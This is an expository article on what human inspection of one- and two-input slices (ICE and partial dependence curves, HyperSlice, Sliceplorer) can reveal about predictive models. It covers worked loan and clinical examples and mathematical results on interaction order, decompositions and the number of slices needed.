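# What human inspection of low-dimensional slices can reveal about high-dimensional model behaviour

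## What a slice shows and what an inspector looks for

A predictive model takes a list of numbers and returns another number. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, debt and age and return the chance of default, while a hospital's might take a few dozen measurements and return a patient's risk of dying. If the model has one input, anyone can check it by drawing its graph. A model with two inputs forms a surface, which can be drawn as a contour map. With more inputs, people can't draw the whole model directly, so they draw parts of it. They vary one or two inputs, hold the others fixed or average over them, and look for anything that seems wrong in the resulting curve or map.

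Statisticians and engineers have worked this way for decades, and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of fast models that stand in for slow computer simulations, still covers such plots among its basic tools. Friedman (2001) introduced the most popular averaged version in *Greedy Function Approximation*. He wrote that a collection of these plots "can seldom provide a comprehensive depiction" of a model, but that it often gives helpful clues, especially when inputs act mostly alone or in small groups. How much an inspector can conclude from a clean set of plots therefore depends on which failures would be visible in them.

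### Cutting through a model

Write the model as a function $f(x_1, \dots, x_d)$ of $d$ inputs. Take a toy loan model with three of them: yearly income and debt, both in thousands of dollars, and age. Suppose it computes the chance of default, in percent, as

$$f = 10 + 0.5 \cdot \text{debt} - 0.1 \cdot \text{income}$$

and then adds 20 for anyone who is at least 62 years old and owes more than 30. Think of that extra 20 as an accident of training, something the learning algorithm picked up from a handful of bad loans. The bank can feed applicants to the model and read off the answers, but it cannot read the rule.

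A slice is the model's output plotted over one or two inputs while all other inputs stay at fixed values. The setting that supplies those values is the anchor point. For an anchor $a = (a_1, \dots, a_d)$, the slice over input $j$ is

$$s_j(t) = f(a_1, \dots, a_{j-1},\, t,\, a_{j+1}, \dots, a_d).$$

When we anchor the loan model at an applicant who earns 50, owes 10 and is 40 years old, the slice over age is a flat line at 10 percent, and age seems not to matter. When we raise the debt to 40, the slice is flat at 25 percent up to age 62 and at 45 percent from there on. A model's failure region is the set of inputs on which it behaves unacceptably. Here it contains every applicant aged at least 62 with a debt above 30, and the first slice misses it completely because the debt is fixed at 10.

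The anchor point can be a made-up case. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) describes Prospector, a program in which an analyst drags sliders to make up a "fictional" patient and sees how the predicted risk changes. The fictional patient is the anchor point, and moving one slider moves along a slice.

A projection, unlike a slice, flattens all the data points onto one or two axes. For example, a scatterplot of defaults against age would show every past applicant, whatever their income. But Torsney-Weir, Sedlmair and Möller (2017) point out in *Sliceplorer* that projections suffer from "false distances", in which two points that touch on the plot may lie far apart on the inputs it leaves out.

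A projection and a slice can suggest different conclusions about the same data. O'Connell, Hurley and Domijan (2016), in *Conditional Visualization for Statistical Models*, used records of children's lung function, measured as the air a child can blow out in one second. In a projection that plots lung function against smoking alone, smokers appear to have healthier lungs. They then fitted a model on sex, age, height and smoking and cut slices through it. For 14-year-olds who were 67 inches tall, the model predicted slightly worse lung function for smokers, as one would expect. For a six-year-old girl who was 55 inches tall, it predicted better lung function if she smoked, although no six-year-old in the data did.

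That last slice had left the support, the part of input space where data actually occur, and entered an extrapolation region, where the training data do not constrain the model. This happens easily. In *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models*, Hurley, O'Connell and Domijan (2021) took datasets with 2,000 cases and 15 numeric inputs, cut slices through 30 anchor points in each, and counted the cases within a fixed distance of each slice. With randomly chosen real cases as anchors, the average count was 16 for a dataset on Ames houses and 8.2 for one on decathlons. For simulated data with independent inputs, it was about 1, the anchor case itself. Using cluster centres as anchors raised the averages for the real data to 33.6 and 23.3, but barely raised the average for the simulated data.

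Whether odd behaviour outside the support matters depends on the inputs the model will receive in future. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, plotted a pneumonia model's risk against heart rate and found a flat, raised stretch between 38 and 125 beats per minute, the range where healthy heart rates fall. The data held no patients in that range. Heart rate was missing for 91 percent of patients, mostly because it was normal, and had been filled in as zero. The raised stretch affects no one as long as hospitals keep entering zero for normal heart rates, but if one hospital starts entering the true number, the model will overstate the risk of its healthiest patients. This is less of a concern in engineering design, where the designer can often set each input freely. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional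 Expectations* (2025) assumes independent inputs for that reason, but warns that correlated inputs can make the curves misleading.

Some machine-learning papers use "slice" in another sense, to mean a group of cases that share a property, such as all applicants over 62. "Data subset" is a clearer name for such a group. An error rate on a data subset averages over real people who differ in many ways, whereas a slice shows how the model's output changes as one hypothetical applicant is varied in one or two respects. Drawing a slice requires no data beyond the anchor.

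### From single curves to an average

Real cases make natural anchors. An individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve, is a one-input slice anchored at one observed case. If $x_{i,\setminus j}$ stands for case $i$'s values on every input except $j$, the curve is

$$\mathrm{ICE}_{i}(t) = f(t,\; x_{i,\setminus j}).$$

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing one such curve for every case, all in the same plot. (Other writers call the single curve a ceteris paribus curve, "other things equal"; *midr* (2025), which describes a software package for explaining models, does so and keeps the name ICE for the whole bundle.) Friedman's partial dependence curve came earlier. It sets input $j$ to $t$ for all $N$ cases in a dataset, leaves their other inputs alone, and takes the mean prediction:

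$$\mathrm{PD}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(t,\; x_{i,\setminus j}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{ICE}_{i}(t).$$

The second equality follows from the definition of the ICE curve. At each point on the horizontal axis, the partial dependence curve is the mean of the ICE curves.

In the loan model, averaging can hide a large effect on a single applicant. Suppose the dataset has ten applicants who all earn 50, of whom nine owe 10 and one owes 40. Plotted against age, nine ICE curves are flat at 10 percent and the tenth steps up from 25 to 45 percent. The partial dependence curve, which averages them, steps up from 11.5 to 13.5 percent. A reader could easily mistake this 2-point rise for a mild and sensible effect of age, when one applicant faces a 20-point penalty. Friedman recognized this problem and suggested computing a few single slices, anchored at randomly drawn training cases,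 to judge how much they differ from the average.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) proposes the accumulated local effects (ALE) curve for correlated inputs. The curve averages small changes in the model's output near observed cases and adds them up.

### Showing many slices at once

A single slice shows only a small part of a model's behaviour. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes*, a 2026 paper on models that estimate the abundance of molecules, describes a one-input slice as a complete picture when the model has one input, a good local picture when it has two, and "substantially less informative" in high dimensions. Designers of visualisation software have responded to this limit by showing many slices together, and two of their designs have opposite strengths.

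*HyperSlice* (van Wijk and van Liere, 1993) displays a function of many variables as a square grid of slices. The panel in row 3, column 5 shows the output in shades of grey as inputs 3 and 5 vary. Panels on the diagonal are one-input graphs, and each panel above the diagonal has a rotated copy below it. All the slices pass through one anchor, the "current point". The user moves it by dragging any panel, and the other panels then redraw. On the loan model, the age–debt panel would show the failure region as a block in one corner, whatever the anchor's income, because the failure depends only on those two inputs (its interaction order is two).

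Van Wijk and van Liere thought that with all inputs on view in various combinations, "the chance that important relations are overlooked is small". They did not report how many relations viewers overlooked, and their demonstration used a synthetic function with only four inputs. The slices also cover very little of the input space. By their figures, slices for 10 inputs with 25 steps along each take 28,125 evaluations of the function, while a full grid at that resolution has $25^{10}$ points, about 95 trillion. They also conceded that it is difficult, "if not impossible", to form a complete mental image of the function from the panels.

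Sliceplorer, the system of Torsney-Weir and colleagues, replaces the two-input maps with one panel per input. Each panel overlays many one-input slices, each from a different anchor. The anchors come from a Sobol sequence, a method for spreading points evenly through a space, so the user does not have to search for good ones. Pointing at a curve in one panel highlights the curves from the same anchor in all the others. In the loan model's age panel, some curves would step up at 62 and the rest would stay flat. A viewer would see the step immediately, but would have to use the highlighting to work out that the curves with the step come from anchors with high debt.

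One-input slices take up much less space because they need only $d$ panels, while two-input slices need one for each pair of inputs, or $d(d-1)/2$. With 20 inputs, that is 20 panels against 190, not counting HyperSlice's mirrored copies. Torsney-Weir and colleagues acknowledge that, of the methods they compared, only HyperSlice could show how two inputs act together. They recommend one-input slices as a first pass.

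### What an inspector checks

The simplest thing to look for is a curve that slopes the wrong way. Torsney-Weir and colleagues trained four models to predict Boston house prices from 13 inputs and looked at the slices over crime rate. In one model, a support vector machine with a polynomial kernel, most of the curves rose, meaning that it predicted higher prices as crime increased. A neural network with one hidden layer also had several rising curves, but a network with two hidden layers did not have this problem. The researchers took this as a reason to prefer the two-layer network, though they did not test whether it predicted prices better for new houses.

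A second sign is a jump or dip where the real relationship should be smooth. Krause and colleagues found one in a model of patient risk. Predicted risk should have risen with blood glucose, but it dipped at exactly the average value. A histogram under the plot showed that most patients were at the average, because someone had filled in missing glucose readings with it. Chen and colleagues found the same kind of flaw in an intensive-care model, at a blood-oxygen ratio of about 323. Sixty percent of patients had no measurement, usually because they looked well, and their missing values had been replaced with the average of the others. Patients whose true ratio was near 323 were in real danger, but the model rated them safe. The flaw barely reduced the model's overall accuracy, so checking that alone would have missed it.

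Inspectors also ask whether the size of an effect is believable. In the pneumonia model, the raised stretch added 0.22 to the risk score of patients with normal heart rates, while patients whose heart rate was recorded as zero, most of whom also had normal heart rates, got −0.04. The 0.22 stretch was flat, so the clue was its height rather than its shape.

Finally, the output may depend on an input that it should not use, or should not use in a given way. For example, under US lending rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014), a lender may not take a prohibited basis into account when evaluating creditworthiness, but a statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor so long as an elderly applicant's age does not count against them. Commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) extends this to some systems that sort applicants by age into separate scorecards.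 A slice over age shows almost directly whether a model follows the rule at the fixed values of the other inputs. The toy loan model follows it at a debt of 10 but breaks it at a debt of 40. A flat age slice also cannot rule out that the model uses age indirectly through a correlated input, such as the number of years since a first bank account.

A computer could run most of these checks faster than a person, and at far more anchor points. To test direction, it can raise the income of every applicant on file and flag each case in which the predicted risk goes up. But somebody has to write the rule first. People look at plots because they may recognise a failure that nobody thought to test for. The valley at the average glucose value is easy to check, but only once a person has thought of it. Chen and colleagues note that earlier users of the pneumonia data had not noticed the gap in heart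 rates.

Once a viewer has recognised a pattern, researchers can write a statistical test to look for it in other data. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, began with exploratory plots of death risk among pneumonia patients. They repeatedly saw sudden jumps at round numbers and stretches where sicker patients appeared safer, as with serum creatinine (a marker of kidney trouble) above 5 mg/dL. They traced both patterns to treatment, since doctors act at round-number thresholds and give patients above them more aggressive care. They then wrote a statistical test for each pattern and applied the method to three decades of intensive-care records. The curves that showed sicker patients as safer were faithful to the data but would be dangerous to use, because a hospital that trusted them might withhold the care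 that had made those patients safer.

### Three conditions for a catch

For an inspector to catch a failure, the slice must pass through the failure region, the plot must show the failure, and the person must notice it. In terms of probability,

$$P(\text{catch}) = P(\text{pass}) \times P(\text{show} \mid \text{pass}) \times P(\text{notice} \mid \text{show}).$$

The chance of catching a failure is a product of probabilities, so it can't exceed the smallest of them. If slices meet a failure region one time in ten, even a skilled inspector with clear plots will catch it at most one time in ten.

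Whether a slice passes through a failure region depends on geometry, and much of this can be worked out mathematically. Torsney-Weir and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Ackley function, a standard test for optimisation algorithms, which has one deep, narrow minimum. They drew slices of the five-input version from evenly scattered anchors. Most of the curves clustered around a value of 10, and only one came close to the minimum at 0. If that minimum had been a failure region, only that curve would have revealed it. The Chen and Lengerich cases avoid this problem because both teams used additive models, which sum one curve per input, sometimes with added terms for pairs. Plotting these curves and terms shows the whole model, so no region stays hidden. Their successes are therefore little evidence of how often slices through an ordinary neural network would hit a failure region.

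A plot can include a failure without making it visible. The partial dependence curve of the loan model includes the applicant with the high debt but shows the penalty at only a tenth of its size. Scale and clutter can also hide what a plot contains. In Sliceplorer all panels share one vertical axis, so a single extreme curve squashes the others against the top or bottom. When Torsney-Weir and colleagues overlaid 500 slices of another test function, they could not tell whether the curves were bowls or a mixture of rising and falling lines. Grouping the curves by shape and colouring each group showed that one group rose, another fell, and a third stayed low.

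To notice a dip at 323, a viewer has to know enough to find it strange and be paying attention. After finding that dip, Chen and colleagues wrote a program to search for spikes at the average value. It flagged 4 of the 13 continuous inputs it examined in the intensive-care data. One was heart rate, whose plotted curve had a small spike that the researchers had not noticed.

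## Mathematical results: what slices determine about the whole function

Even if an inspector reads every plot perfectly, what slices reveal about the rest of the model depends on how its inputs combine. One slice per input is enough to work out every prediction if each input acts on its own. But if three inputs act together, even thousands of two-input slices can leave the predictions between those slices completely undetermined.

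### Splitting a function into terms

Any function of $d$ inputs equals a constant, plus one term for each input, one for each pair, one for each triple, and so on:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \sum_{j<k<l} f_{jkl}(x_j, x_k, x_l) + \dots + f_{1 \dots d}(x).$$

*On decompositions of multivariate functions* (Kuo, Sloan and colleagues, 2010) gives formulas for splitting a function of $d$ inputs into $2^d$ terms, one for each subset of the inputs. A function of 20 inputs has 1,048,576 terms, but only 211 of them (the constant, 20 one-input terms and 190 two-input terms) can be plotted with at most two input axes.

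The split isn't unique, because we could always move a bit of the constant into one of the curves. To pin it down we need a rule for what counts as the constant, and two rules are common. One of them uses averages and goes by the name functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) traces it to Hoeffding in 1948 and Sobol' in 1969. The constant is the mean prediction. The term for input $j$ is the mean prediction with $x_j$ held fixed, minus the constant, and the pair term subtracts everything the smaller terms already explain:

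$$f_0 = \mathbb{E}[f(X)], \qquad f_j(x_j) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_j, X_{\setminus j})] - f_0,$$

$$f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_j, x_k, X_{\setminus jk})] - f_j(x_j) - f_k(x_k) - f_0.$$

The partial dependence curve for input $j$ is therefore $f_0 + f_j$. When the inputs are independent, the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the model's output. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) explains that engineers use this to rank inputs by importance.

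The other rule replaces each average with a single evaluation at an anchor point. Rabitz and Aliş (1999), in *General foundations of high-dimensional model representations*, set out a general theory of such splits for chemistry, where the anchored version is known as cut-HDMR. Write $s_j$ for the one-input slice through the anchor $a$ and $s_{jk}$ for the two-input slice. Then

$$f_0 = f(a), \qquad f_j(x_j) = s_j(x_j) - f(a),$$

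$$f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) = s_{jk}(x_j, x_k) - s_j(x_j) - s_k(x_k) + f(a).$$

The constant, single-variable and pair terms of the anchored decomposition can all be computed from slices. *Clustering based Multiple Anchors High-Dimensional Model Representation* (2023) describes these slices as "lines and planes passing through the anchor". The anchored terms take little computation because they need no averaging, but their variances generally don't add up to the function's total variance.

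The toy loan model shows how much the terms depend on the rule. With the anchor at an income of 50, a debt of 10 and an age of 40, the constant is 10, the age term is zero, and the age–debt term is 20 for anyone aged at least 62 who owes more than 30. If we raise the anchor's debt to 40, the age term becomes a 20-point step at 62, and the age–debt term cancels that step for older applicants who owe 30 or less. For the averaged version, suppose the inputs are independent, one applicant in five is at least 62, and one in ten owes more than 30. The 20-point penalty on an older applicant with a large debt then splits into 0.4 in the constant, 1.6 in the age term, 3.6 in the debt term and 14.4 in the age–debt term.

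In all three versions, no term needs more than two inputs. The interaction order of a function is the size of the largest group of inputs with a nonzero term. It doesn't depend on the anchor, because of a theorem that *Constructive Approximation of High-Dimensional Functions with Small Efficient Dimension* (Rieger and Wendland, 2024) states for continuous functions. If $f$ can be written without terms that involve a certain group of inputs together, then the anchored split has no such terms either. A badly chosen anchor therefore can't create a three-way interaction in a function that has none, though it can make the terms look strange.

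When inputs are correlated, the terms of the averaged version overlap and their variances no longer sum to the function's total variance. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) derives the terms explicitly for dependent inputs, provided the data density stays above some positive level throughout a box, which rules out extrapolation regions. The anchored version doesn't depend on where the data lie, so its algebra holds whether or not the inputs are correlated, but its slices may run through combinations of inputs that no real applicant has.

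### When two-input slices are enough

If the interaction order is at most two, the sum stops after the pair terms, and we can substitute the slices into it. Each one-input slice appears once in its own term, and $d-1$ pair terms subtract it again. After collecting everything, we get

$$f(x) = \sum_{j<k} s_{jk}(x_j, x_k) - (d-2)\sum_j s_j(x_j) + \frac{(d-1)(d-2)}{2}\, f(a).$$

So the two-input slices through one anchor determine the whole function exactly. (The one-input slices are lines on the two-input maps, so they add no information.)

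For example, suppose a loan applicant earns 30, owes 40 and is 70 years old, and the slices pass through an anchor with income 50, debt 10 and age 40. At the applicant's values, the three maps give 27 for income and debt, 12 for income and age, and 45 for debt and age. The one-input slices give 12 for income, 25 for debt and 10 for age, and the model's output at the anchor is 10. The formula gives $27 + 12 + 45 - (12 + 25 + 10) + 10 = 47$, which is the model's output for this applicant, even though none of the slices contains the applicant.

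If a model with 10 inputs has order two and the anchor is a grid point, the 28,125 evaluations behind the panels of a display like HyperSlice determine the model's output at all 95 trillion points of the full grid.

Even when slices determine the whole function, someone still has to combine them to find its extreme values. Consider an additive model with 20 inputs that predicts a risk of 10 percent at the anchor, and suppose each input can raise this by up to 3 percentage points. No one-input slice goes above 13 percent and no two-input slice goes above 16 percent, but the model predicts 70 percent when all 20 inputs are at their worst. The slices contain enough information to calculate this, but a viewer who checks each panel separately for alarming values won't find any. A computer can search the reconstructed function for its highest value, which is easy for an additive model because each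 curve can be maximised separately.

The safest way to know that the order is at most two is to build the model so that it has to be. Additive models with pair terms qualify, and so does any sum of decision trees that make at most two splits before reaching a prediction. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (Liu and Hiabu, 2026) compares the errors of XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many trees, when trained with trees of depth two and with trees of depth up to ten. On a dataset about the age of abalone, the typical error was 2.22 for the shallow trees and 2.21 for the deep ones. On a dataset about auctions, it was 1,973 for the shallow trees and 369 for the deep ones. These results come from a single split into training and test data, so small differences mean little, but the auction gap is far too large to dismiss. Problems seem to vary in how much they need beyond pairs, and we can't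 tell from slices of the finished model how much a given problem needs.

### A product of three inputs

The function $f(x) = x_1 x_2 x_3$ has three independent inputs, each distributed uniformly between $-1$ and $1$. Its output ranges from $-1$ to $1$, and all three inputs matter equally.

The partial dependence curve for $x_1$ is $x_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[X_2] \cdot \mathbb{E}[X_3]$, which is zero everywhere because the other two inputs average to zero. The two-input version for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $x_1 x_2 \cdot \mathbb{E}[X_3]$, also zero. By symmetry every one-input and two-input partial dependence plot is flat, and someone who looked only at these would conclude that the model ignores its inputs. In functional ANOVA the constant, the one-input terms and the pair terms all vanish, and the entire function sits in the three-way term. The argument needs only independent inputs with distributions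 symmetric about zero, so the even spread isn't essential. (Fitted models can show the same cancellation.)

Two inputs can interact even if their two-input plot is flat. Herbinger and colleagues use Friedman and Popescu's definition, under which two inputs interact if the effect of changing one depends on the other, meaning that the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f / \partial x_1 \partial x_2$ isn't zero everywhere. Here that derivative equals $x_3$, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact strongly when $x_3$ is near $1$, and just as strongly in the opposite direction when $x_3$ is near $-1$.

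Slices through the origin are no more informative. Each one fixes at least one input at zero, so the product is zero everywhere on the slice and the slice is flat. The origin is a poor anchor for this function, but an obvious one to pick because it is the average case.

When we anchor at $(1, 1, 1)$ instead, the slices have plenty of structure. The one-input slices are the sloping lines $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and the two-input slices are the surfaces $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_3$. Someone who assumes that the order is at most two would put these into the reconstruction formula and get

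$$\hat f(x) = x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - (x_1 + x_2 + x_3) + 1.$$

At $(-1,-1,-1)$ this gives $3 + 3 + 1 = 7$. The true value is $-1$.

For a general anchor, the two-input slice over $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $a_3x_1x_2$, the one-input slice over $x_1$ is $a_2a_3x_1$, and the others look alike. Subtracting the reconstruction from the truth leaves

$$f - \hat f = x_1x_2x_3 - a_3x_1x_2 - a_2x_1x_3 - a_1x_2x_3 + a_2a_3x_1 + a_1a_3x_2 + a_1a_2x_3 - a_1a_2a_3,$$

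and the right-hand side factors into

$$f(x) - \hat f(x) = (x_1 - a_1)(x_2 - a_2)(x_3 - a_3).$$

With the anchor at $(1,1,1)$, the error at the opposite corner is $(-2)^3 = -8$, the true value of $-1$ minus the estimate of $7$. With the anchor at the origin, the error is $x_1x_2x_3$, the whole function. The error is zero wherever some input equals its anchor value. Every point of every slice meets this condition, so inspecting the slices cannot reveal the error.

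It would be easy to find anywhere else. One evaluation at $(-1,-1,-1)$ returns $-1$ where the reconstruction predicted $7$, which proves that the order is above two. A quick check on any set of slices is to rebuild the function from them and compare it with the model at other points. A mismatch proves that the reconstruction is wrong. Agreement supports the reconstruction but doesn't prove it, since the two could still differ between the points tested.

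### Why a guarantee needs an assumption

Could more anchors close the gap? Suppose an inspector draws every two-input slice through each of $m$ anchors $a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(m)}$, for a model with at least three inputs. Now consider a second model

$$g(x) = f(x) + M \prod_{i=1}^{m} \left(x_1 - a^{(i)}_1\right)\left(x_2 - a^{(i)}_2\right)\left(x_3 - a^{(i)}_3\right).$$

A two-input slice varies only two inputs, so at least one of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ keeps its anchor value, which makes one factor of the added term zero. The two models therefore agree on every two-input slice. They differ almost everywhere else, and the difference can be as large as we like because $M$ can be any number. The added term is a polynomial in three inputs, so knowing that the model is differentiable isn't enough to rule out such differences.

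A local counterexample is closer to a realistic failure. Finitely many slices fill no volume in three or more dimensions, so some small ball always misses them all. A model could behave well everywhere outside that ball and do anything inside it.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves similar results for methods that explain a single prediction. It defines an explanation as informative if knowing it, in addition to the prediction, further narrows down what the model could predict on a random sample of cases. One explanation it studies is the gradient, which gives the slope of the output in each input at one point. If the model could be any differentiable function, gradients at any finite number of points are uninformative. Limiting how steep the function can be doesn't change this. The gradient becomes informative only if there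 is also a limit on how fast the slopes can change.

Günther and colleagues don't cover slices, but the same reasoning applies. If the inputs have a continuous distribution, a random sample will almost surely miss every inspected slice, and a continuous function can take any values at the sampled points without changing on those slices. This standard is strict because it counts only what an inspector can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave high-probability conclusions to future research, and an inspector may be content with a good chance of hitting a failure region.

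For certainty, the inspector has to bring in an assumption from outside. A limit on the interaction order is one option. Another is to know the form of the function. Suppose someone knows that $f$ is a product of one-input functions, and that it isn't zero at the anchor. Then one-input slices are enough:

$$f(x) = \frac{\prod_{j} s_j(x_j)}{f(a)^{\,d-1}}.$$

For $x_1x_2x_3$ anchored at $(1,1,1)$, this recovers the function and gives the correct value of $-1$ at $(-1,-1,-1)$. The same slices gave $7$ when we assumed order two. The plots provide no reason to prefer one assumption over the other.

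Liu and Hiabu use this idea in a model they designed to be readable. It sums a few stages, each the difference between two products of positive one-input functions. Because these functions are positive, their averages can't cancel to zero as they did for $x_1x_2x_3$, so each product can be rebuilt, up to a constant, from its own one-input partial dependence curves. This works because the builder knows which products are in the model and can plot them separately. The partial dependence curves of the whole model could still be flat.

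### How many slices a smoothness bound requires

The remaining option is to limit how fast the output can change. Each input is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two points is the largest difference in any one input. A Lipschitz bound $L$ means that the output changes by at most $L$ times the distance. Suppose the output stays at or below $T$ on every slice, and the inspector wants to conclude that it never exceeds $T + \varepsilon$ anywhere.

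The function is then at most $T + \varepsilon$ at every point within $\varepsilon/L$ of a slice. This is not guaranteed at points farther away. A function that equals $T$ on every slice and rises at rate $L$ with distance from the nearest one satisfies the bound and looks acceptable on every plot, but it exceeds $T + \varepsilon$ at every such point. So the guarantee covers the whole cube only if every point of the cube lies within $\varepsilon/L$ of some slice.

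A two-input slice covers a lot of ground in two directions and very little in the others. A point is close to it only if all $d-2$ fixed inputs match the anchor to within $\varepsilon/L$. The points that satisfy this take up at most $(2\varepsilon/L)^{d-2}$ of the cube's volume. To cover the whole cube, the number of slices $N$ must satisfy

$$N \ge \left(\frac{L}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{d-2}.$$

This bound is about as good as possible, because an inspector who always varies the same two inputs and spaces the anchors evenly over the others needs only this many slices, apart from rounding up.

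Take $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so that one slice covers a fifth of the range of each fixed input. Three inputs then need 5 slices, and five inputs need 125. Ten inputs need 390,625, which would take four and a half days to view nonstop at one per second. Twenty inputs need 3.8 trillion, which would take about 120,000 years. One-input slices require five times as many, because the exponent is $d-1$ instead of $d-2$. Two-input maps also take at least as much computing as testing single points. Evaluating every map on a five-by-five grid, the coarsest that gives the guarantee, takes $5^d$ evaluations in total, the same number as point testing.

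The inspector also needs to know $L$. The steepest slope on any slice gives only a lower bound on $L$, because the model may be steeper elsewhere. The toy loan model has no Lipschitz bound because its prediction jumps by 20 points at age 62.

Limiting the interaction order avoids the exponential growth. Rieger and Wendland had earlier studied functions that are sums of terms with at most $n$ inputs each. If such a function is suitably smooth, the number of evaluations needed to approximate it well grows only polynomially with $d$. In the 2024 paper they extend the approach to functions that also have higher-order terms, as long as those terms are small.

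There is some evidence that many models are nearly of this kind. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* reports experiments on synthetic and real data in which low-order terms often captured most of the signal in a model's output. This is much more reassuring for someone who wants to understand typical predictions than for someone looking for rare failures, because "most of the signal" is an average over cases. Suppose a model's predictions have a standard deviation of 10 points, and it wrongly adds 20 points for one applicant in a thousand. The error contributes about 0.4 to a variance of 100. If the error depends on five inputs at once, low-order terms could account for more than 99 percent of the variance and still omit most of the error.

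### An impossibility theorem about summary scores

People who check models often use attribution scores instead of plots. These scores give each input a single number for its contribution to one prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular scores can be no better than random guessing, but this result does not apply to slices.

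The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for a case add up to the model's prediction for that case minus the model's average prediction over a baseline set of cases. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-input functions, each input gets the score its function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties. The theorem also requires that the baseline include cases outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the class of possible models be fairly rich, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size.

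For example, suppose income is the only input, an applicant earns 50, and the baseline consists of two people who earn 20 and 80. One model predicts a risk of 10 percent at all three incomes, but 12 percent at 45 and 8 percent at 55. Another model agrees with it at 20, 50 and 80 but swaps the values at 45 and 55. Completeness forces income's score to be $10 - (10 + 10)/2 = 0$ under both models, so the applicant cannot learn from the score whether earning slightly more would lower the predicted risk. A slice from 45 to 55 shows whether it would.

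Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of a test in which a user sees only the scores and must decide between two hypotheses about the model, for instance that the output rises with income or that it falls. Specificity is the chance that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that they reject it when the second is true, each taken for the worst model in the class. A user who ignores the scores and rejects the first hypothesis at random with probability $\tau$ has specificity $1-\tau$ and sensitivity $\tau$, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no test based on complete and linear scores can make this sum larger than 1.

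This is a worst-case statement, so it leaves open whether the scores usually work. To find out, the researchers trained small neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores could predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data. The researchers got the correct answers from short one-input slices, which they made by taking 20 copies of a case, varying one input across them by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction, and running the network on each copy.

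They also say that direct evaluation works, because a model's behaviour near a case consists of its outputs there, and a user can always learn it by computing enough of them. In one example, the Lipschitz bound is 1 and the user wants to know whether changing 10 inputs together, each by up to 5 percent, can raise the output by 1 percent. They calculate that roughly 20,000 evaluations at random points would have about a 90 percent chance of finding such a change if one exists, with no false alarms.

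That figure looks too optimistic for the worst case. It holds if the output peaks a little way inside the region. If the peak is in a corner, the target is half as wide in each of the 10 directions, and by the same formula random sampling would need about 22 million evaluations. A regular grid with three values per input needs only $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ points, and at least one of them is close enough to any peak to reveal it. But Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the number of direct evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, and this applies to grids too. For 20 inputs, the grid would need about 3.5 billion points.

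## Mathematical results: how often a slice meets a failure region

Projections and slices are good at showing opposite kinds of structure. Furnas and Buja (1994), in *Prosection views*, found that projections easily display structure of low dimension, while slices, which they call sections, easily display structure of low codimension. The codimension of a set is the dimension of the whole space minus the dimension of the set. In a space of 20 inputs, a curve has codimension 19, and a wall that divides the space in two has codimension 1. If we project both onto two axes, the curve is still a curve, but the wall usually covers the whole plot. A two-input slice cuts the wall along a line, which is easy to see, and almost certainly misses the curve. (For structure in between, Furnas and Buja combine the two operations into "prosections".)

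Inspecting slices therefore tends to reveal failures that fill a large part of the space or stretch across it, and to miss those that occur only when many inputs have specific values at the same time.

### Counting dimensions

A flat set of codimension $c$ consists of the points that satisfy $c$ linear equations. A two-input slice leaves two unknowns, which can usually satisfy two equations but not three. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that, in a space of dimension $D$, two flat sets in general position meet if their dimensions add up to at least $D$ and typically miss each other otherwise. In three-dimensional space, a line and a plane nearly always meet, because $1 + 2 = 3$, but two lines usually miss each other. With 20 inputs, a two-input slice reliably meets only flat sets of dimension 18 or 19.

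Real failure regions have some thickness, so a slice has at least a small chance of hitting them. Gordon's escape theorem extends the counting rule to thick sets by giving them an effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which the set is long compared with its distance from the anchor. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, applied the theorem to the set of network weights with low error. A random subspace through the starting weights very probably hits this set (strictly, the set with any dents filled in) if the subspace's dimension and the set's effective dimension add up to more than $D$, and very probably misses if they add up to less. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, use the same sharp transition to predict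 how many random directions training will need.

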